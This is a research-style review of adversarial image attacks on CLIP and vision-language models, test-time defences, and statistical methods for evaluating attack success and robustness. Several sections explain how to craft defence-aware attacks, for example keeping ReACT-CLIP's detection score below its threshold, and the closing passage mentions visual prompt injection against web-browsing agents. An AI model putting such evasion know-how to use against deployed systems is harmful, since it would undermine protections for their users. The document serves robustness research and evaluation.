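Zhang and colleagues tested CLIPure with AutoAttack and report 91.1 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 71.7 percent for the best earlier method. On ImageNet at 4/255, they report 72.6 percent, compared with 59.6 percent. They also report that CLIPure's average robustness over 13 datasets at 4/255 was roughly twice FARE's.

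The geometry of CLIPure-Cos gives some reason for caution. Let u be the direction of the picture's features and b that of the blank caption. Every step moves the features within the plane that contains u and b, so the cleaned features always have the form pu + qb for some numbers p and q. The similarity to the caption t_k of class k is then proportional to

$$p\,\cos(u,t_k)+q\,\cos(b,t_k)$$

The first term is CLIP's original score, including any error the attack has caused. The second adds a bonus that depends on how close each class caption is to the blank one. For small steps, p and q are both positive. If the attack has given a wrong class a lead of 0.10 in the original score, cleaning can correct the error only if the right class's bonus is large enough to outweigh that lead. An attacker who allows for the bonus needs a bigger lead, and the attack budget may well permit one.

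That makes 91.1 percent a surprisingly high figure. AutoAttack's flaw with randomised defences can't explain the result for CLIPure-Cos, which uses no random numbers, but AutoAttack wasn't designed with this correction in mind either. The most convincing test would be an attack that maximises the wrong class's lead after the bonus, using exact gradients through every cleaning step.

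## Correcting features and checking answers at test time

CLIPure repairs a picture's features by moving them towards a neutral caption. Other test-time defences for CLIP attack the incoming picture a second time, adjust the class captions to suit it, or use random noise to find which way to move its features. For models that answer in words, a defence can collect several answers and keep what they agree on. Nearly all the published scores for these methods come from attacks that don't take the defence into account.

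### Counterattacks

TTC, short for test-time counterattack, adds its own perturbation to the incoming picture. The defender doesn't know the right class, so the counterattack can't aim for it. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Counterattacks*, write TTC's objective as moving the features as far as possible from where they are:

$$\delta_c=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_c}\;\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\big\|_2$$

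Here x is the picture as received and ε_c is the defender's own budget. PGD finds an approximate solution in a few steps. If an attacker has moved the features to a wrong place, moving them away from it may be enough to restore the right answer. Doing the same to an unaltered picture can make a right answer wrong, so TTC first checks for signs of an attack. Attacked pictures tend to look unusually stable under weak noise, which Xing and colleagues call false stability. TTC therefore adds weak random noise and counterattacks only if the features barely move.

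Moving away from a wrong position doesn't guarantee moving towards the right one. Jiang and colleagues argue that TTC searches too narrowly, and they widen the search with a method called DOC (directional orthogonal counterattack). At each step it adds a random direction r⊥, at right angles to the gradient direction g:

$$d=g+\lambda\,r_\perp$$

The constant λ sets how much randomness to add, and DOC also averages d over recent steps. Under ten-step PGD at 4/255 on 16 datasets, average accuracy was 21.22 percent with TTC and 31.02 percent with DOC. Average clean accuracy fell from 61.51 percent to 55.63 percent with TTC and 58.26 percent with DOC. TTC's loss was much larger on ImageNet, where clean accuracy fell from 59.72 to 32.36 percent.

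*When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (Kim and Um, 2026) introduces MAC, which runs the counterattack on both the picture and a lightly altered copy, then averages the two results. MAC also scales each counterattack by how far another alteration of the picture moves the features. Under 100-step PGD at 4/255 on ten datasets, MAC scored 45.2 percent, compared with 6.8 percent for TTC.

TTC's scores vary a good deal between papers. Malik and colleagues report 31.33 percent on nine datasets under 100-step PGD at the same budget. Kim and Um tested six of those datasets, and TTC averaged 8.5 percent on them. With that average, TTC would have needed about 77 percent on the other three to reach 31.33 percent overall. That is nearly its clean accuracy there, so the choice of datasets can't explain the gap. The two papers probably used different settings. In Kim and Um's tests, TTC also did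 much less damage to accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures, scoring 51.8 percent, which is consistent with it intervening less often.

### Adjusting the captions to the picture

CLIP's class captions normally start with fixed words such as "a photo of a". Prompt tuning replaces these words with adjustable vectors. Test-time versions adjust the vectors separately for each picture, without knowing its class. They make many altered copies of the picture and tune the vectors to make CLIP's predictions more confident. Uncertainty is usually measured by entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log p, which is zero when one class gets all the probability.

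The original method minimised the entropy of the average prediction over the copies. If p_i is the prediction for copy i and p̄ the average, this splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}H(p_i)\;+\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p)$$

The entropy terms on the right measure each copy's uncertainty, and the KL terms measure how much the copies disagree. Reducing disagreement helps with ordinary pictures, but under attack it can pull the predictions for copies that CLIP still classifies correctly towards the majority's wrong answer. R-TPT, Sheng and colleagues' method, therefore minimises only each copy's entropy, as Fu and Zhang explain in their overview. It then combines the predictions, giving more weight to the copies it rates as reliable. TAPT, another 2025 method, also adjusts vectors on the image side and aims to bring the features of attacked pictures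 closer to those of clean ones.

In Kim and Um's test, R-TPT scored 37.5 percent under attack and TAPT scored 12.3 percent, though TAPT ran on a different CLIP encoder. Neither lowered average clean accuracy. But the tuning is slow. R-TPT took 6.73 seconds per picture, compared with 0.06 for plain CLIP and 0.14 for MAC.

### Moving features past an average

AOM, also from 2025, corrects the features directly. It makes M copies of the picture, adds different Gaussian noise η_i to each, and averages their features:

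$$f_{\text{anc}}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}f(x+\sigma\eta_i),\qquad \tilde f=f(x)+\alpha\,\big[f_{\text{anc}}-f(x)\big]$$

Here f(x) is the picture's feature vector, scaled to length one, and f_anc is the average, called the anchor. Noise disrupts a finely tuned perturbation, so the anchor of an attacked picture tends to lie closer to the right class than f(x) does. With α = 1, the corrected features equal the anchor. AOM uses α = 1.2, so if the anchor lies 0.5 units from the attacked features, the correction moves them 0.6 units, past the anchor. The noise level σ is 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels.

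AOM corrects every picture in the same way, whether or not anyone has attacked it. Defend-CLIP, a 2026 variant, measures how far the features move under weak noise and under stronger noise, and applies AOM's correction only if the difference is large. ReACT-CLIP, the method of Malik and colleagues, uses that measurement to set the strength of the correction too. If d_low and d_high are the two distances, it computes

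$$r=\frac{d_{\text{high}}-d_{\text{low}}}{d_{\text{low}}},\qquad \sigma=0.03+0.042\,r$$

For example, if the features move 0.2 under weak noise and 0.5 under stronger noise, r is 1.5 and σ is 0.093. A more heavily attacked picture usually has a larger r, so it gets a stronger correction.

ReACT-CLIP uses a separate score to decide whether to correct a picture's features. It slightly rotates, blurs or recolours the picture and measures how much CLIP's class probabilities change. It adds this change, J, to r and corrects the features only if the total is at least 0.7. This check left 95.44 percent of clean pictures uncorrected and caught 93.24 percent of those attacked at 1/255. The whole procedure takes 14 runs of the encoder and no gradients.

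### Why ReACT-CLIP's accuracy stays flat

In August 2026, Malik and colleagues compared these defences on 12 datasets under ten-step PGD. SS-TPT is a later prompt-tuning method. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

| Defence | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 66.52 | 3.40 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| TTC | 62.57 | 32.35 | 23.31 | 9.74 | 5.52 |
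| DOC | 62.87 | 43.65 | 32.44 | 9.77 | 2.08 |
| MAC | 66.14 | 23.72 | 33.29 | 18.98 | 8.75 |
| SS-TPT | 63.27 | 55.19 | 36.66 | 24.22 | 13.10 |
| AOM | 50.60 | 55.86 | 49.62 | 30.83 | 13.33 |
| Defend-CLIP | 62.70 | 47.42 | 46.85 | 28.14 | 10.64 |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.38 | 58.47 | 61.04 | 59.92 | 59.83 |

ReACT-CLIP scores close to 60 percent at every attack budget, while the other defences' scores fall sharply. Part of its advantage at 16/255 comes from using a larger α of 2.0. With α set to 1.2, the value AOM uses, ReACT-CLIP scores 40.2 percent at that budget.

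None of the attacks on test-time defences in this comparison took the defence into account. Malik and colleagues also set the formula for σ using Caltech256 images attacked with ten-step PGD at the same four budgets, and Caltech256 is one of the 12 test datasets. However, ReACT-CLIP held up at budgets of 24/255 and 32/255, which they hadn't used to set the formula.

A flat curve is a warning sign, because accuracy should fall as the attack budget grows. ReACT-CLIP's accuracy is lowest at 1/255. The pattern is stronger with 100-step PGD on nine datasets, where accuracy rises from 58.99 percent at 1/255 to 64.25 percent at 16/255, almost equal to its clean accuracy of 64.59 percent. Malik and colleagues explain that weak attacks are harder to tell from clean pictures, so some go uncorrected. That accounts for the measurements, but true robust accuracy can't be higher at 16/255 than at 1/255.

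The curve is probably flat because the attack gains little from a larger perturbation. Plain CLIP's accuracy is already down to 3.40 percent at 1/255, so a larger perturbation can cause few additional errors. PGD still continues to increase the loss, which raises r and makes ReACT-CLIP correct more strongly. More steps can have the same effect. At 16/255, on the same nine datasets, ReACT-CLIP scored 64.25 percent under 100-step PGD but 57.19 percent under a ten-step attack with a different loss.

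AOM has a related anomaly, scoring higher on attacked pictures than on clean ones. It scored 50.60 percent on clean pictures and 55.86 percent on pictures attacked at 1/255. On CIFAR-10, it scored 55.10 percent on clean pictures and 74.26 percent on pictures attacked at 4/255. As with ATAC, the perturbation gives the correction a direction to reverse, which a clean picture lacks. Malik and colleagues found that attacking pictures CLIP already gets wrong inflates such scores, so they left those pictures unaltered in their tests, but AOM's anomaly remained.

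When r + J is below 0.7, ReACT-CLIP returns plain CLIP's answer, and plain CLIP is easy to fool. An attacker who knew this would maximise CLIP's error while keeping r + J below 0.7. At 1/255, nearly 7 percent of the attacked pictures stayed below that threshold even though PGD did not optimise for this.

### Looking for agreement between answers

A defence can compare a model's answers to different versions of the same picture. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) starts with a check that takes little compute. It makes ten versions of the picture by cropping, masking pixels, blurring and JPEG compression, and measures how far the encoder's features move. Kadvil and colleagues set the threshold for this movement so that about 95 percent of clean pictures pass. The model answers any picture that passes as usual.

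For the remaining pictures, the model captions the original and all ten versions. If the captions agree closely enough, VALD returns the original's caption. Otherwise, a larger language model without access to the picture merges the captions and drops details that appear in only one or two. Captioning took 1.8 seconds per picture without a defence, 1.9 when a picture passed the first check and 22.9 when it went through every stage. If 5 percent of clean pictures go through every stage, the average for all clean pictures is about 3 seconds.

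Kadvil and colleagues scored captions by how close their meaning was to that of human captions, with a maximum score of 1. On clean pictures, LLaVA scored 0.722. One attack on its encoder reduced this to 0.268, and VALD raised it to 0.716. Under the same attack, Qwen3-VL scored 0.534 without VALD and 0.711 with it. Captions can still agree on an error. When Kadvil and colleagues added heavy noise to a picture of two motorcycles, the captions for most of the versions mentioned three, and so did the merged caption.

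M-Attack, one of the attacks tested, uses random crops while computing the perturbation, so it tests VALD against an attacker who anticipates cropping. A version of VALD that used only crops scored 0.359, the same as no defence. The full mixture scored 0.673, because M-Attack doesn't account for masking, blurring or compression. An attacker could include those too by averaging the loss over all four kinds of change.

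*PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) changes the question instead of the image, because a perturbation tuned to one wording may fail on another. A language model rephrases the question in five ways and splits each version into three simpler questions about visible facts. The vision-language model answers all 15. The language model then combines each set of three answers into one, and a majority vote over the five results picks the final answer.

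On VQAv2, PDA raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy under PGD at 2/255 from 44.5 to 75.4 percent. On ImageNet-D, a set of synthetic pictures to classify, accuracy under the same attack rose from 24.8 to 57.0 percent. Clean accuracy on ImageNet-D also rose, from 62.5 to 75.8 percent, so some of the improvement under attack probably comes from better questioning rather than from resistance to the perturbation. In a test on the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, PDA increased the time per picture from 4.5 to 15.5 seconds.

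Xu and colleagues also tried attacks that average the gradient over PDA's random choices. On VQAv2, accuracy fell from 75 percent to 72 when they averaged over rephrasings and to 70 when they averaged over ways of splitting the question. Averaging over both lowered it only to 74 percent. An attack that accounts for more of the defence should not do worse, so the combined attack probably used too few samples or steps.

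The attack used to test PDA also looks weak. At 4/255, LLaVA without a defence still answered 42 percent of the VQAv2 questions correctly. In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests at that budget, LLaVA answered only about 31 percent correctly even with hardened encoders. The two groups may have used different questions or scoring rules, but an undefended model should not score higher than a hardened one. PDA may also help less against attacks on the encoder alone, which corrupt the features regardless of the question.

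### Comparing test-time defences with trained encoders

Fu and Zhang's January 2026 overview concludes that training-free defences perform better than adversarial fine-tuning. It bases this on a comparison across nine datasets, using a small version of CLIP and ten-step PGD at 1/255. Averaged over the datasets, the three fine-tuned encoders (TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE) scored between 18 and 23 percent under attack. AOM scored 35 percent and TTC scored 39. COLA, which realigns a picture's features with those of the class captions, scored 46.

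The overview doesn't say which weights the attacks used, but its figures suggest that attacks on the fine-tuned encoders used the fine-tuned weights. TeCoA's 21.9 percent on the flower dataset matches the 21.94 percent that Xing and colleagues measured with an attacker who had the deployed model's weights, which for TeCoA are the fine-tuned ones. AOM and TTC are normally tested against attacks that don't account for the defence. The rows therefore measure robustness to different kinds of attack, as they do in the ReACT-CLIP comparison.

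A fairer comparison could change the ranking. If the small FARE encoder kept nearly all its clean accuracy on images made against the original CLIP, as the one in LLaVA did, it would score about 54 percent at 1/255 in Malik and colleagues' tests. That is far above TTC's 32.35 and not much below ReACT-CLIP's 58.47. If both kinds of defence instead faced attacks designed for them, TTC's advantage would probably disappear. Su and Balogh's defence-aware attack reduced TTC's accuracy to 1.28 percent at 4/255, while the fine-tuned encoders kept between 0.87 and 5.63 percent at that budget in Malik and colleagues' comparison. The datasets differ, so this is only a rough guide.

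The overview's figures for clean pictures don't have this problem. The test-time methods AOM, TTC and COLA averaged between 57 and 62 percent on them, compared with 34 to 47 for the fine-tuned encoders, so they do have an advantage there, at least over these small, briefly trained encoders. Some users may also want both kinds of defence. When Jiang and colleagues added DOC to fine-tuned encoders, accuracy at 1/255 rose by a further 4 to 5 points.

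### What happened to earlier defences of this kind

Defences that run an optimisation on each incoming picture are older than TTC. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine of them on image classifiers, with an attacker who knew the defence. (They use "adaptive" for defences that adjust to each input, not for attacks.) The table shows seven of the nine, with accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

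| Defence | What it does to the picture or model | Reported | Re-tested | Classifier alone | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Adversary | Raises confidence in the predicted class | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Hedge Defense | Raises the loss summed over all classes | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Contrastive reversal | Makes the features of altered copies match | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
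| SODEF | Adds a layer that solves a differential equation | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| AID-purifier | Lowers a detector's suspicion | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Score-based purification | Adds noise and removes it with a generative model | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |
| Self-supervised purification | Makes the outputs for altered copies match | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |

The first five defences in the table ran on classifiers already adversarially trained. Four made the classifier less robust, and Anti-Adversary made no difference. Score-based purification gave an ordinary classifier some real robustness, but its 33.7 percent was well below what adversarial training achieved alone.

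Anti-Adversary and Hedge Defense are early counterattack methods. Anti-Adversary changes the picture to make the model more confident in the class it already predicts. This almost never changes the prediction, so a picture that fools the classifier also fools the defended version. The reported gain came from masked gradients, because a model confident almost everywhere has a nearly flat loss. Croce and colleagues used an attack that needs only the predicted label and measured 66.6 percent accuracy both with and without the defence.

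TTC avoids this particular flaw because pushing features away from their current position can change the prediction. Both older methods also depend on a robust classifier. They scored 0.53 and 1.38 percent on plain CLIP at 4/255, even though the attack Jiang and colleagues used did not take the defence into account.

Several of the original evaluations had run AutoAttack on the undefended classifier and transferred the resulting images. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when its attack fails. It often fails against a robust classifier, so most of the transferred images were clean. SODEF scored 60.9 percent on these images. When Croce and colleagues transferred the altered images even where they hadn't fooled the first classifier, SODEF scored 52.2 percent.

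Croce and colleagues recommend starting with transferred attacks and black-box attacks, to check that the defended model is more robust than the underlying model. The evaluator should then attack the full defence with exact gradients if possible, and with several approximations if not. For randomised defences, the attack should average over the randomness or fix it. Finally, the evaluator should write an attack specifically for the defence and confirm that it does more damage than one that ignores the defence. Croce and colleagues still consider test-time adaptation a promising direction.

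### Attacks designed for the CLIP defences

Kim and Um followed much of this advice for MAC. They computed gradients through the whole method, using approximations for the steps that have no usable gradient. This attack reduced MAC's average accuracy at 4/255 to 17.5 percent, compared with 47.4 percent under AutoAttack.

They gave the same images to the other defences, and TTC scored 2.4 percent and R-TPT 36.2 percent. TTC's score fits Su and Balogh's result. R-TPT's score doesn't show that it resists informed attackers, because this was a transferred attack, using images that nobody had designed to defeat R-TPT.

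An attack on AOM would be simpler to write. Its correction consists of encoder runs, an average and a weighted sum, all of which have exact gradients. The attacker would replace plain CLIP's features with the corrected ones and average the loss over the noise:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\Big[L\big(\tilde f(x+\delta;\eta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

With ten noisy copies per picture, each gradient takes about 11 times as much computation as one for plain CLIP. Malik and colleagues didn't run such an attack on AOM or ReACT-CLIP.

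Attacking R-TPT takes much more computation, because the attacker has to account for the tuning it does on every picture. At 6.73 seconds per run, 100 steps of PGD through the full defence would take at least 11 minutes per picture, and averaging over the defence's random copies would add to that.

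## What a small attack-only baseline measures

An attack-only baseline takes little compute compared with a test of a defence. The encoder attack by Zini and colleagues took about 100 seconds per image against Qwen2.5-VL on one graphics card, so 100 images would take under three hours. Attacking the whole model took more than 20 minutes for one image and still failed.

### The parts of a baseline

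The researcher has to fix a named model, a set of images, an attack with its budget, a scoring rule and some controls. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran a baseline of this kind on LLaVA and on Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model from Meta. Their choices differed from Zini and colleagues' at almost every point:

| Part | Zini and colleagues | Fox and colleagues |
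|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5-VL, Granite-Vision, FastVLM, Phi-3.5-Vision | LLaVA-1.5-13B, Llama 3.2 Vision |
| Images | 1,000 from ImageNet | 500 picture-question pairs from VQAv2 |
| Attack | 50 steps through the encoder | 5 to 30 steps of PGD through the whole model |
| Budget | 0.05 to 0.20 | 2/255 to 255/255 |
| Scoring rule | A language model compares two descriptions | The answer must match one a person gave |
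| Control | Description of the clean image | Accuracy on clean images |

A full description of the model includes its settings. Llama 3.2 Vision answered 42.8 percent of Fox and colleagues' clean questions correctly, while Meta had reported 75.2 percent on the full dataset. Fox and colleagues attribute most of the gap to details such as prompt wording and image preparation.

The scoring rule has to set how many tries the attacker gets. Suppose a single try works 30 percent of the time and tries are independent. An attacker who makes ten tries per image and keeps the best will succeed on 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent, of images. Both figures are correct success rates for the same attack, but the first is for one try per image and the second is for ten.

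### Two controls

The clean image shows how often the model is wrong without any attack. *Grounding-Driven Attack* demonstrates why this matters. Its attack, computed on CLIP and transferred to other models, reached a success rate of 93.6 percent against BLIP-2 on questions about text in pictures, and 56.2 percent against Kimi-VL, another open model. BLIP-2 looks far more vulnerable. But the same table gives rates of 88.8 and 8.0 percent for clean images, so the attack added about 5 points for BLIP-2 and 48 for Kimi-VL. (The paper defines success as turning a right answer into a wrong one. Clean images would score zero under that rule, so the table seems to count every wrong answer.)

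The other control is random noise of the same size as the perturbation. If noise changes the answer nearly as often as the attack does, the model is unstable and there is nothing special about the attack's perturbation. Noise also tests the scoring rule. Zini and colleagues' judge may sometimes mark two accurate descriptions as different, and running it on noisy pictures would show how often that happens. They don't report such a test. It would probably not change their conclusion, given success rates of at least 93 percent, but it would show how much of that success is due to the attack.

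### The quantity behind the percentage

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. They work this out for jailbreaks written as text prompts, but the idea carries over to images. Let D be the population of images from which the researcher drew the sample, a the attack and f the model. Let s be 1 if the output counts as a success for the attacker and 0 if it doesn't. The baseline estimates

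$$\alpha=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[s(f(a(x)),x)\big]\qquad\text{by}\qquad\hat\alpha=\frac{k}{n}$$

where k is the number of successes among n images. An attacker who may choose any attack in the permitted set 𝒜 can do at least as well:

$$V=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\max_{a'\in\mathcal{A}}s(f(a'(x)),x)\Big]\;\ge\;\alpha$$

An attack-only baseline gives a lower bound on the model's vulnerability under the threat model, so the researcher can claim that the model is at least this vulnerable without having found the best attack. A weak attack makes that result less impressive but doesn't invalidate it. When a defence is tested, a single attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a weak attack makes the defence look more robust than it is.

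The bound depends on accurate scoring. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the ideal criterion for success from the fallible judge that applies it in practice. *Grounding-Driven Attack* compared four language models as judges on 100 attacked examples, and pairs of judges agreed on 84 to 98 percent of them. Agreement doesn't prove that the judges were right, since they could share errors. But if a judge counted 90 successes in 100 images and was wrong about ten of the images, at least 80 of those successes would be real.

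### Ninety successes in a hundred images

A different sample of 100 images would have given a slightly different count. A 95 percent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It comes from a procedure that captures the true rate in about 95 percent of repeated samples. The Wilson interval is a good choice for yes-or-no outcomes:

$$\frac{\hat\alpha+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\;z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat\alpha(1-\hat\alpha)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

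For 95 percent confidence, z is 1.96. With 90 successes in 100 images, the centre is (0.9 + 0.0192)/1.0384 = 0.885 and the half-width is 0.060. The interval runs from about 82.6 to 94.5 percent.

The more familiar formula, α̂ ± 1.96 standard errors, gives 84.1 to 95.9 percent, but it is less reliable for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many evaluations in which they knew the true rate. With 100 questions, the formula's 95 percent intervals contained that rate only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that Wilson intervals contained the true rate 94.6 percent of the time with 100 samples and 95.6 percent with 15, compared with 91.4 and 72.2 percent for standard t-intervals. The familiar formula fails when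 every attack succeeds, because its standard error is then zero and the interval shrinks to the single value of 100 percent. The Wilson interval for 100 successes in 100 images runs from 96.3 to 100 percent.

An interval 12 points wide is precise enough to support the claim that a model is easily fooled. Its lower end is 82.6 percent, and a model that fails on four images in five is easily fooled by any ordinary standard. If random noise of the same size changed 5 answers in 100, the Wilson interval for noise would run from 2.2 to 11.2 percent, far below the attack's. Even if the attack had succeeded only 60 times in 100, the lower end of its interval would be just above 50 percent.

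More images narrow the interval slowly. With 900 successes in 1,000, it runs from 88.0 to 91.7 percent, so ten times as many images make it about a third as wide. The extra precision matters more when comparing models. If the attack fools one model on 90 of 100 images and another on 84 of a separate 100, an approximate 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −3 to 15 points. Both models are easily fooled, but these results don't show which is more vulnerable. Attacking both models on the same images usually helps, because hard and easy images then affect both.

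The calculation assumes that the images are independent draws from the population of interest. Five questions about each of 20 pictures don't amount to 100 independent tests, because one badly corrupted picture can spoil all five answers. Bowyer and colleagues found that ordinary intervals are also unreliable for small samples grouped in this way. The interval covers only the random variation from sampling images, not the effect of using a different attack, which can be much larger.

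### When the attack is too weak

Fox and colleagues' results show how loose the lower bound can be. Their attack lowered LLaVA's accuracy from 87.4 percent to 79.0 at a budget of 8/255. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026), a stronger attack at half that budget lowered a smaller LLaVA's accuracy on the same dataset from 76.7 percent to 1.5. In 2024, Schlarmann and colleagues had already lowered that model's accuracy from 74.5 percent to zero at 4/255, using 500 images. The two versions of LLaVA have different language models but the same type of CLIP encoder. Fox and colleagues also scored more leniently, accepting any answer that contained a human answer or was part of one. These differences are unlikely to account for a gap of more than 75 points in accuracy under attack.

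Even at a budget of 255/255, which puts no limit on changes to the image, LLaVA scored 51.4 percent. Some of that score may come from questions a model can guess without seeing the picture, but a strong attack should be able to make the model get those wrong too. Fox and colleagues used only 30 steps at this budget, and they acknowledge that computing costs limited their search for better settings.

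Their finding that the visual input is vulnerable still holds, because a weak attack can only understate the vulnerability. Their comparison between the models is much less reliable. They suggest that Llama 3.2 Vision may be more robust than LLaVA, because its accuracy dropped by at most 10.4 points while LLaVA's dropped by up to 36. But Llama's accuracy rose from 33.0 percent at 8/255 to 37.4 percent at 128/255, a sign that the attack may have worked badly. Llama also started with the unexplained shortfall on clean images. Its small drop could mean that the model resists attack, that the attack worked badly on it, or that it had less accuracy to lose.

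Including a well-studied model such as LLaVA in a baseline also lets researchers check their own code. If a standard attack at 4/255 leaves LLaVA mostly accurate, the loss, step count or image preparation is probably wrong. Reproducing the near-total failure that others have found gives researchers some reason to trust the same code on a newer model. Their result on the newer model can then serve as a reference point for anyone who attacks that model later with the same images, budget and scoring rule.

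### What a high success rate leaves open

An attack success rate of 90 percent applies only to the model tested. Zini and colleagues' targeted attack succeeded in 47.1 percent of cases against Granite-Vision at a budget of 0.10 but only 1.6 percent against Phi-3.5-Vision, so neither figure would have helped predict the other.

The rate also doesn't show how often a stronger attack would succeed. By default, *Grounding-Driven Attack* computes its perturbations on one CLIP encoder, and the resulting images fooled GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, 16.6 percent of the time. When the attack used three CLIP encoders and randomly transformed the picture during the optimisation, the rate was 80.0 percent. A baseline with only the default attack would have given a valid lower bound, but a reader who took 16.6 percent as the level of risk would have greatly underestimated it.

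A small attack-only baseline also doesn't predict how a defended version of the model would perform. In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, the images that defeated LLaVA did little harm once it had a hardened encoder, but a direct attack on the hardened version did a good deal of harm. A baseline measures only the attack on the undefended model, which isn't enough to infer the other two results.

### How published attack studies treat defences

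Leaving defences out is a design choice, and some small studies include a simple defence alongside the attack.

Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) describe *Evasion Attacks* as deliberately narrow and meant to be accessible to students. Their image experiment attacks a small classifier of handwritten digits rather than a vision-language model. PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.15 lowered the classifier's accuracy from 98.63 to 32.47 percent. Rounding the finished adversarial images to 16 brightness levels raised it to 46.56 percent. The gain was between 14.08 and 14.60 percentage points across five random starts. They call such preprocessing a partial mitigation and include it as an illustration, not as evidence of strong protection.

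Their caution is justified, because the gain may depend on the budget they chose. Digit images are mostly pure black and white, and an attack at full strength turns a black value of 0 into 0.15. If the 16 levels are evenly spaced, they lie 1/15 apart, and the nearest one to 0.15 is 2/15, or 0.133. The same shift happens in white pixels, so rounding would do little more than shrink the perturbation from 0.15 to 0.133. Hummel and colleagues measured 75.14 percent accuracy at a budget of 0.10 and 32.47 percent at 0.15. Linear interpolation gives about 46.7 percent at 0.133, almost exactly the defended score. Rounding would similarly do nothing at a budget of 0.20, which is exactly three levels, and would enlarge a perturbation of 0.17 to 0.20.

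*Grounding-Driven Attack* is a larger study whose main subject is a new attack, with a test of four cleaning methods in an appendix. These are the attack success rates in percent, with the average taken over eight models:

| Processing | Average | LLaVA | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.25 | 55.4 | 16.6 |
| Rounding | 41.95 | 51.2 | 17.0 |
| JPEG compression | 29.39 | 34.2 | 8.4 |
| NRP, a learned purifier | 30.80 | 35.8 | 10.0 |
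| DiffPure | 25.83 | 31.0 | 12.6 |

The first three averages are slightly too high, since the eight individual rates give 42.0, 40.3 and 28.9.

The attack did not account for defences, so the table shows only how well these images survive processing. JPEG's lower rate means that compression spoils many of the finished perturbations. The table omits results for processed clean pictures, so the cleaning itself could have caused some of the remaining failures. It also covers only the default attack, and the stronger version, which raised the rate against GPT-4o to 80.0 percent, might survive cleaning better because it is optimised on transformed pictures.

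The paper tests preprocessing methods because they need no access to a model's internals. It leaves out adversarial training, which needs large amounts of data and computing, for lack of resources. Zini and colleagues list defences as future work without saying why they omitted them. Fox and colleagues do the same, although their background section reviews the rules for testing defences and they call research on defences for these models essential.

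## Why judging defences needs a separate study

A researcher who has just finished an attack-only baseline has a folder full of adversarial images. Running them through JPEG compression and checking whether the model recovers would take an afternoon. The case against judging a defence that way has five premises:

1. An attack-only baseline fixes its attack in advance.
2. A claim that a defence works concerns the best attacker who knows the defence.
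3. A fixed attack that fails therefore can't establish that the defence works.
4. A fair test needs a new attack for each defence, more computing, repeated runs if the defence is random, and a measure of the harm to clean images.
5. A small sample of images can't rank defences.

The point about fixed attacks is logical and applies to any team, but cost and sample size matter most for small studies, which have fewer resources.

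### Why a failed attack proves so little

Researchers fix a baseline's attack so that others can repeat it and compare models. They can tune it on the undefended model first, because tuning doesn't make a success any less real. But they don't redesign it to beat a defence, because the study doesn't include one. Carlini and colleagues warn that researchers have tuned existing attacks, including their default settings, only against existing defences, so there is a good chance these attacks will do badly against a new one.

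Whether a defence claim has to cover informed attackers is more contested. Many designers of test-time defences for CLIP claim protection only against attackers who don't know about the defence. A fixed attack is a reasonable test of that narrower claim, and the argument here doesn't apply to it. In their paper on ReACT-CLIP, Malik and colleagues add that the defender doesn't know the attacker's budget either. But they have published ReACT-CLIP's code and settings, so an attacker can easily learn about the defence, while the defender has no similar way to learn the budget.

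If the claim does cover informed attackers, a fixed attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Surviving one still counts as evidence, and an invented example shows roughly how much. Suppose that one new defence in five works, that working defences survive a fixed attack 95 percent of the time, and that failing ones survive it 80 percent of the time. The probability that a surviving defence works is then

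$$\frac{0.2\times 0.95}{0.2\times 0.95+0.8\times 0.80}\approx 0.23$$

The test raises the probability that the defence works only from 20 to 23 percent. If only 20 percent of ineffective defences survived a defence-aware attack, the same calculation would give 54 percent. A test is informative only if ineffective defences usually fail it. All thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had looked good in their designers' own tests.

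### What a fair test of one defence takes

Each defence needs its own attack because defences fail in different ways. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. They grouped their attack ideas into six themes, and even the most widely useful one, attacking the whole defence from end to end, applied to only seven.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) attacks each defence separately. The attacker gets up to ten rounds of queries against each defended system and can't reuse what it learned from one defence when attacking the next. The systems tested are AI systems that operate a web browser, and the attacks use misleading text on web pages instead of altered pixels.

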